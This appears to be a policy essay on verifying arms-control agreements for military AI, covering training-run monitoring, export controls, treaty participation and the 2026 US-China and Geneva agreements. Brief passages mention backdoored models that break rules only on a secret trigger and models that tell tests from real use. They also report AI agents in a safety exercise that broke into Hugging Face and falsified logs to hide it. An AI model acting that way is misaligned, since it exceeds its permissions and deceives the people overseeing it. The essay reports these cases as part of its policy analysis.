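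*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a verification system has to record evidence of each separate computing job. Measuring only totals, such as how many operations a site performed, might be less intrusive, but the essay argues that this would not be enough to stop secret development. If this is right, negotiators can't avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy by asking for less detail, and have to find ways to check detailed records without reading them.

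Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will make it possible to verify compliance without exposing secrets. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both countries could still train new models, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. Even under this modest agreement, regular reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and interruptions could show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, this information might reveal when a new model is due or how quickly a country could expand its AI effort in a crisis.

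AI makes this worse because a system that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at drawing such unwanted inferences. States also have to consider what future systems will be able to extract from data they hand over today. Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

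The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show that science alone can't decide how much doubt is acceptable. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, though this would have been difficult to do without leaving other traces. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

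Daley's circle is a plausible danger, but he doesn't show that it is unavoidable. The missile negotiators of the 1980s escaped a similar circle by limiting what inspectors could see. An agreement on AI could require each site to give a yes-or-no answer every week, even if it had not started a new training run. A year of such answers would contain at most 52 bits per site, and the fixed schedule would hide how often the laboratory ran experiments.

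The greater difficulty arises when a check reports that a site is not complying. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring can miss violations but never raises a false alarm, whereas real equipment can break down and raise one. If 500 sites reported every week and one report in a thousand wrongly indicated a violation, there would be 26 false alarms a year. Each would give the other government a reason to ask for access to a sensitive site, which the owner would have reason to refuse.

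Daley's proposals are meant to slow the circle rather than break it. He wants negotiators to require that every monitoring method separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state confirm what was collected. Independent teams would try to defeat the methods before politicians debate them. An international group of seismologists did similar work for two decades before states agreed on the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley calls for short rounds of testing. He also wants checks during training, because discovering a violation after the model has been finished and copied gives other states no warning.

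### What a model's weights do not show

Some agreements would need to limit what an AI system does. For example, states might agree that their models must not help anyone make biological weapons or must never attack certain targets. Inspectors could not tell whether a model obeyed such a rule even if they knew exactly how much computing power was used to train it.

Part of this problem looks manageable. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification, reports that current methods could probably prove which version of a model is running. Inspectors could then confirm that a government was using the model they had tested rather than an altered one. Companies also have a reason to want this technology, because it would help them detect tampering.

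Establishing what the tested model will do is much harder. An inspector who measures neutrons from a missile can rely on well-understood physics, but Fujimoto and Benz write that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read its future behaviour from them. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a model do, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

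Inspectors would therefore have to rely on testing the model, which can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model breaks a rule in one out of 10,000 situations, 1,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A government that wanted to cheat could make detection much less likely by training its model to break the rule only after receiving a secret signal. Even an honest government might not know how its model would behave in war, especially since Bengio and colleagues warned that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

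Testing a military model could also expose secrets. To find out how it would behave in a crisis, inspectors would need to give it realistic scenarios, and its answers could reveal the owner's plans. The sealed facilities proposed for training records could run the tests and report only whether the model passed. But both governments would first have to agree on the questions without letting either train its model to pass the test.

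## What more potential producers do to treaties and disarmament

As the barriers to military capability fall, more parties must consent to a treaty and its inspectors must watch more sites. Sealing a test facility can reassure two governments about each other, but it reassures them much less if fifty other states can build the same weapon. Companies and armed groups can also become producers, and treaties between states do not bind them. States that give up a weapon may keep the means to rebuild it quickly.

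### Consent, monitoring and outsiders

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that arms control was easier during the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree. Even when a treaty was open to every country, the two could settle the terms between themselves, which made it easier for others to follow. When dozens of countries can make a weapon, no two of them can settle the terms this way.

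The table below uses invented probabilities to show how fast the difficulty grows as producers are added. It assumes that each producer acts independently, with a 95% chance of accepting a proposed treaty and, once inside it, a 2% chance of breaking it without detection. The last column gives the highest chance of an undetected breach that each producer could have while keeping the chance of at least one such breach at 10%.

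| Producers | Chance that all accept | Chance of at least one undetected breach | Breach chance allowed for each producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| **5** | 77% | 10% | 2% |
| **20** | 36% | 33% | 0.5% |
| **100** | 0.6% | 87% | 0.1% |

With 100 producers instead of five, inspectors have twenty times as many suspects and must be about twenty times as sure of each.

Two of the assumptions make the problem look worse than it is. Most treaties need only the parties whose absence would make the others refuse to join, and a breach by a small producer may do little harm. The assumption that producers act independently can make the problem look either worse or better than it is. If producers copy one another, breaches come in clusters, so the chance of having none is higher than the table implies, but a treaty that does fail is more likely to fail completely.

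Companies and armed groups do not sign treaties between states. A treaty reaches them through national law, so its effect depends on the courts and police of the country where they operate. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, says that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons (KPBS, *Killer robots*, 2026). The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November talks in Geneva (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). In Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary group it is fighting both use drones, the UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths to drones.

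### Rebuilding after disarmament

Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1962 that countries that destroy their weapons do not forget how to make them, so a crisis between disarmed states could turn into a race to rearm. The other states get less warning if one of them can rebuild quickly.

Suppose that two states, A and B, have disarmed. A secretly starts to rebuild, and B notices six months later and starts too. If rebuilding takes 24 months, A will have the weapon six months before B, but B will have 18 months' warning in which to protest, impose sanctions or attack the factory. If civilian industry has cut the rebuilding time to three months, A's lead is still six months, but B gets no warning, because A has already had the weapon for three months when B notices.

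Fast rebuilding can also discourage cheating. If B could match A within weeks of noticing, A would gain little from a head start unless it could win a war in that time. B most needs to detect cheating quickly, which is hardest when many parties could cheat.

Software is an extreme case. A government can delete a forbidden model but keep a copy on a drive, or keep the data and code needed to train it again. It could also wait for inspectors to leave and then update a permitted weapon so that it no longer needs human approval. Lamberth and Scharre suggest monitoring the software continuously, or building the permitted program into hardware that nobody can rewrite. They admit that under continuous monitoring, a harmless update just before a war might set off an alarm and convince the other side that the treaty had failed.

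### Why deep disarmament suffers most

Suppose a state hides 20 nuclear warheads. They add about 1% to its force under a treaty that allows each side 1,550 warheads, and 20% under one that allows 100. If everyone else has disarmed, they are the only nuclear weapons in the world. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a ban requires closer monitoring than a high ceiling for the same reason.

Complete disarmament becomes much riskier when there are more producers. An 87% chance that somebody is hiding a few warheads is tolerable while the main powers keep hundreds of their own, but if they have none, it is an 87% chance that somebody has a monopoly. With many producers, states may therefore be able to agree on modest limits and still be right to refuse complete disarmament.

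The argument applies only to weapons that are decisive in small numbers. A hidden stock of 1,000 small drones would hardly matter in a war like Ukraine's, where one side alone buys millions a year. For weapons that matter only in large numbers, a complete ban may be easier to keep than a partial one. Lamberth and Scharre find that states in wartime have generally obeyed total bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because a total ban leaves less to argue about.

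### Keeping the number of producers small

Governments can try to limit the number of producers by controlling something they all need, and for advanced AI the obvious candidate is chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, so controls can work even if someone smuggles a few hundred. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If fewer states can train such models, a treaty needs fewer signatures and inspectors have fewer sites to visit.

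Chip controls become less effective over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a task that takes 16,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. Chip controls also do little to limit the use of models already trained, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, and the lag is now shorter. Lamberth and Scharre therefore think governments may have to restrict exports of the most powerful trained models as well.

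On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, and the ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, offers simpler licences for open-source exports, and does not apply to foreigners who use a model through a website or an app. Newcomers get Chinese models mainly through these routes. The controls could keep unpublished methods from rival companies, but as drafted they would do little to limit the number of armed forces or armed groups with capable AI.

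A government can also change its export controls without consulting anyone. Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips. A state subject to these controls has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually add a producer.

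In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI has too few choke points for any one country to contain it, and cite DeepSeek's success as evidence. Their claim seems too strong for hardware, given TSMC's dominance in chipmaking, but it is right about released models. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies set common rules for themselves and impose stricter ones on everyone else.

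The cartel would make military AI look different from civilian AI so that states could later negotiate limits on particular weapons. It would not limit AI itself. Members' military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and keep a record of their reasoning that people could follow. Auditors would check for these features, and outsiders would have to adopt them to receive military AI from a member. The cartel would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members kept sensitive nuclear technology from India until 2008.

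Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because governments are large customers and exclusion is expensive. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose as much as $600 million a year outside it. Governments can also take over some of the enforcement, as customs agencies do for the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

A cartel would reduce the number of parties that have to agree and would make companies subject to the rules. But a watermark identifies only the military systems that their owners want to declare. A government could cheat by using an unmarked commercial model, and inspectors would again be unable to tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the scheme works only if a secret lead in AI is short and gives a limited advantage, and if the rules do not expose valuable company secrets.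 Leaders who believe that AI will determine who dominates the world would not accept that the advantage is limited.

### Duties on developers and rules on use

Companies make most of the technology, so governments could impose duties on them directly. Boulanin and colleagues, who consulted more than 200 experts for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue for "responsible innovation". Developers would ask early how others might misuse a product, let independent testers examine it, and change the design or the terms of release if the risk is too high. The researchers think that using these practices systematically could prevent or reduce most of the risks civilian AI poses to international security.

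Diplomats have neglected the risk that somebody will adapt a civilian AI model to design a weapon, because they negotiate civilian and military AI separately. The talks that produced the UN's Global Digital Compact excluded military uses of AI, while the UN talks on autonomous weapons have dealt almost entirely with them.

Boulanin and colleagues do not think companies can solve this alone, because competition discourages careful testing. They want governments to set minimum standards, pay for public testing facilities and help small companies, and they want international organisations to coordinate the work.

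Duties of this kind apply to the companies that treaties don't cover, and might slow the arrival of new producers. They would not stop a government from using AI for its own weapons programme. The estimate that they could deal with most of the risks also looks optimistic for open-weight models, because users can often remove the safeguards.

Rules on use, like the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas, do not require factory inspections, so they hold up better when there are many producers. But they depend on reciprocity. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Identifying the attacker is already a problem for such rules, and it is harder when dozens of states and groups fly similar drones. An armed group with no cities or power stations may also have little to fear from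 retaliation.

Accidents can end restraint too. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. The more states that use autonomous weapons, the more chances there are for an error like this.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest basing rules on features that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of intelligent drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones. Compliance would be far easier to check because nobody would have to inspect the software. But Ukraine relies on these drones every day and would object to a ban, and other countries probably would too.

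Confidence-building measures are less ambitious. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes them as voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, to lower the risk of accidental escalation. Unlike arms control, she writes, they do not limit forces or include verification. A hotline can help when the culprit is not a state, although it does not reduce the number of producers or reveal a hidden weapon. If a company's AI agents accidentally attack a foreign hospital, a quick call may persuade the hospital's government that it is not under attack by another state.

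VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that a government can warn its rival only about incidents it has heard of. Both governments would therefore have to make companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on.

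### What the agreements of 2026 require

| Agreement or process | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|
| **New START, which expired on 5 February** | Nothing any longer. It had capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each |
| **US-China summit in Washington, September** | Both governments said they would continue talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. They accepted no limit on AI |
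| **Paris Call, 9 November** | Signatories made voluntary promises on outside testing and on sharing alerts about serious incidents |
| **Trump-Xi understanding in Shenzhen, 19 November** | Nothing in writing |
| **Proposals by American and Chinese researchers** | Nothing, since their authors do not speak for either government |
| **Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, 21 November** | Government experts must develop an instrument within two years. No state has to limit a weapon |

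Rakotoarimanga (2026) explains in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that the expiry of New START removed the last binding agreement on openness about the two largest nuclear arsenals. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. AI was not the main cause. But the treaty is hard to replace partly because of an additional producer, China, which is expanding its arsenal without a ceiling. Rakotoarimanga expects any agreement without China to look incomplete.

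A third party can make arms talks fail even if nobody cheats or distrusts the inspectors. Suppose the United States insists on having as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on having as many as the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads.

The American and Chinese governments described their September summit differently. The Chinese statement said that people must keep AI under human control. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up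 AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by at least a year and that he did not want to open up its technology.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two months later that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke only of working together to keep AI under human control. The two governments had accepted a narrower principle in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls that principle necessary but insufficient, because nobody has agreed on definitions or on how to hold a state to it. Without a definition, an officer who approves a hundred targets with one click is arguably "involved".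 The article proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers, and technical talks on automatic barriers that would stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

Participants in unofficial talks have tried to supply some of the missing detail. Brookings, a Washington research institute, has run a dialogue on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing for years. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Officials can adopt wording from such work, but only governments can turn it into a commitment.

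The Paris Call is unusual because both states and companies signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories. It therefore covers some producers that a treaty would not. But it calls for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

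In Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent a week debating how to address weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a set of rules. The United States offered five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The members compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The experts will also recommend whether the accord should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In the meantime, the existing laws of war apply to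 autonomous weapons as they do to any other.

This is more than the same conference achieved in 2021, when it gave experts ten days to consider "possible measures". But every country is still free to build what it likes until at least 2028.

Some of these measures could still be useful without legal force. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds, because states keep to limits mainly for fear of how others would respond to a breach. The bigger weakness of the 2026 agreements is that they set hardly any limits.

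The number of producers explains only part of this record. New START had only two parties, the United States and Russia, and they let it lapse. The United States and China have agreed on no limits at all. In Geneva, the consensus rule lets any member block an agreement, but a few countries with the most advanced weapons have done more to prevent limits than the many that might acquire such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the usual objectors, and notes that the General Assembly passed its December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3.

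Dumbacher (2025) offers another explanation in *The Path of Most Resistance*, which compares technologies that handle information with those that do physical damage. States have written treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but they have only voluntary norms and confidence-building measures for cyber operations, and nothing for automation. Leaders feel less urgency about harms they cannot see, especially if limits would mean giving up an advantage. On her account, states would probably reach weak, informal agreements on AI even if only a few countries could build it.

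### Whether wide access can create an interest in limits

The opposing view is that the spread of a weapon can make its owners want to limit it. A state benefits from keeping a weapon that no one else has, but once its enemies and their proxies have it too, that advantage shrinks and the state is in more danger. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues offers some support for this view in the case of AI. He thinks the main threat from advanced AI is that it could let individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China would both be targets, and neither would lose a military advantage by preventing this.

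Chemical weapons are the most favourable case, because wide access to them did not prevent disarmament and probably encouraged it. By the 1980s a growing number of countries could make them, and Iraq used them extensively against Iran. The superpowers had nuclear weapons and little need for gas, so they had more to fear from its spread than to gain from keeping it. Almost every country has since joined the 1993 convention, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared.

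But Lamberth and Scharre attribute the success of the chemical weapons ban mainly to the weapons' limited value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, and states keep them because they are useful. The low value of chemical weapons also helps the ban survive cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. This was terrible for the victims, but it gave Syria no power over other members, so they had no reason to rearm.

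Anti-personnel landmines are cheaper still, and almost any army or armed group can make them. Campaigners and sympathetic governments avoided the consensus rule by negotiating a ban outside the UN conference, a route that Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recommends for autonomous weapons. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty, so many potential producers can agree, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

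Their absence eventually weakened the mine ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. The ban has been weakest where a member faces a dangerous neighbour outside it, which is also where a limit would do most to ease the security dilemma.

Autonomous drones are cheap, like landmines, but armies value them much more. A treaty among willing states might therefore attract many signatures and still leave out the countries that make and use the most drones. If wide access creates an interest in limits, the major powers should become more willing to accept them as cheap drones start to hurt their own forces. Russia, however, was still resisting binding rules in Geneva 17 months after it lost strategic bombers to smuggled quadcopters in June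 2025.
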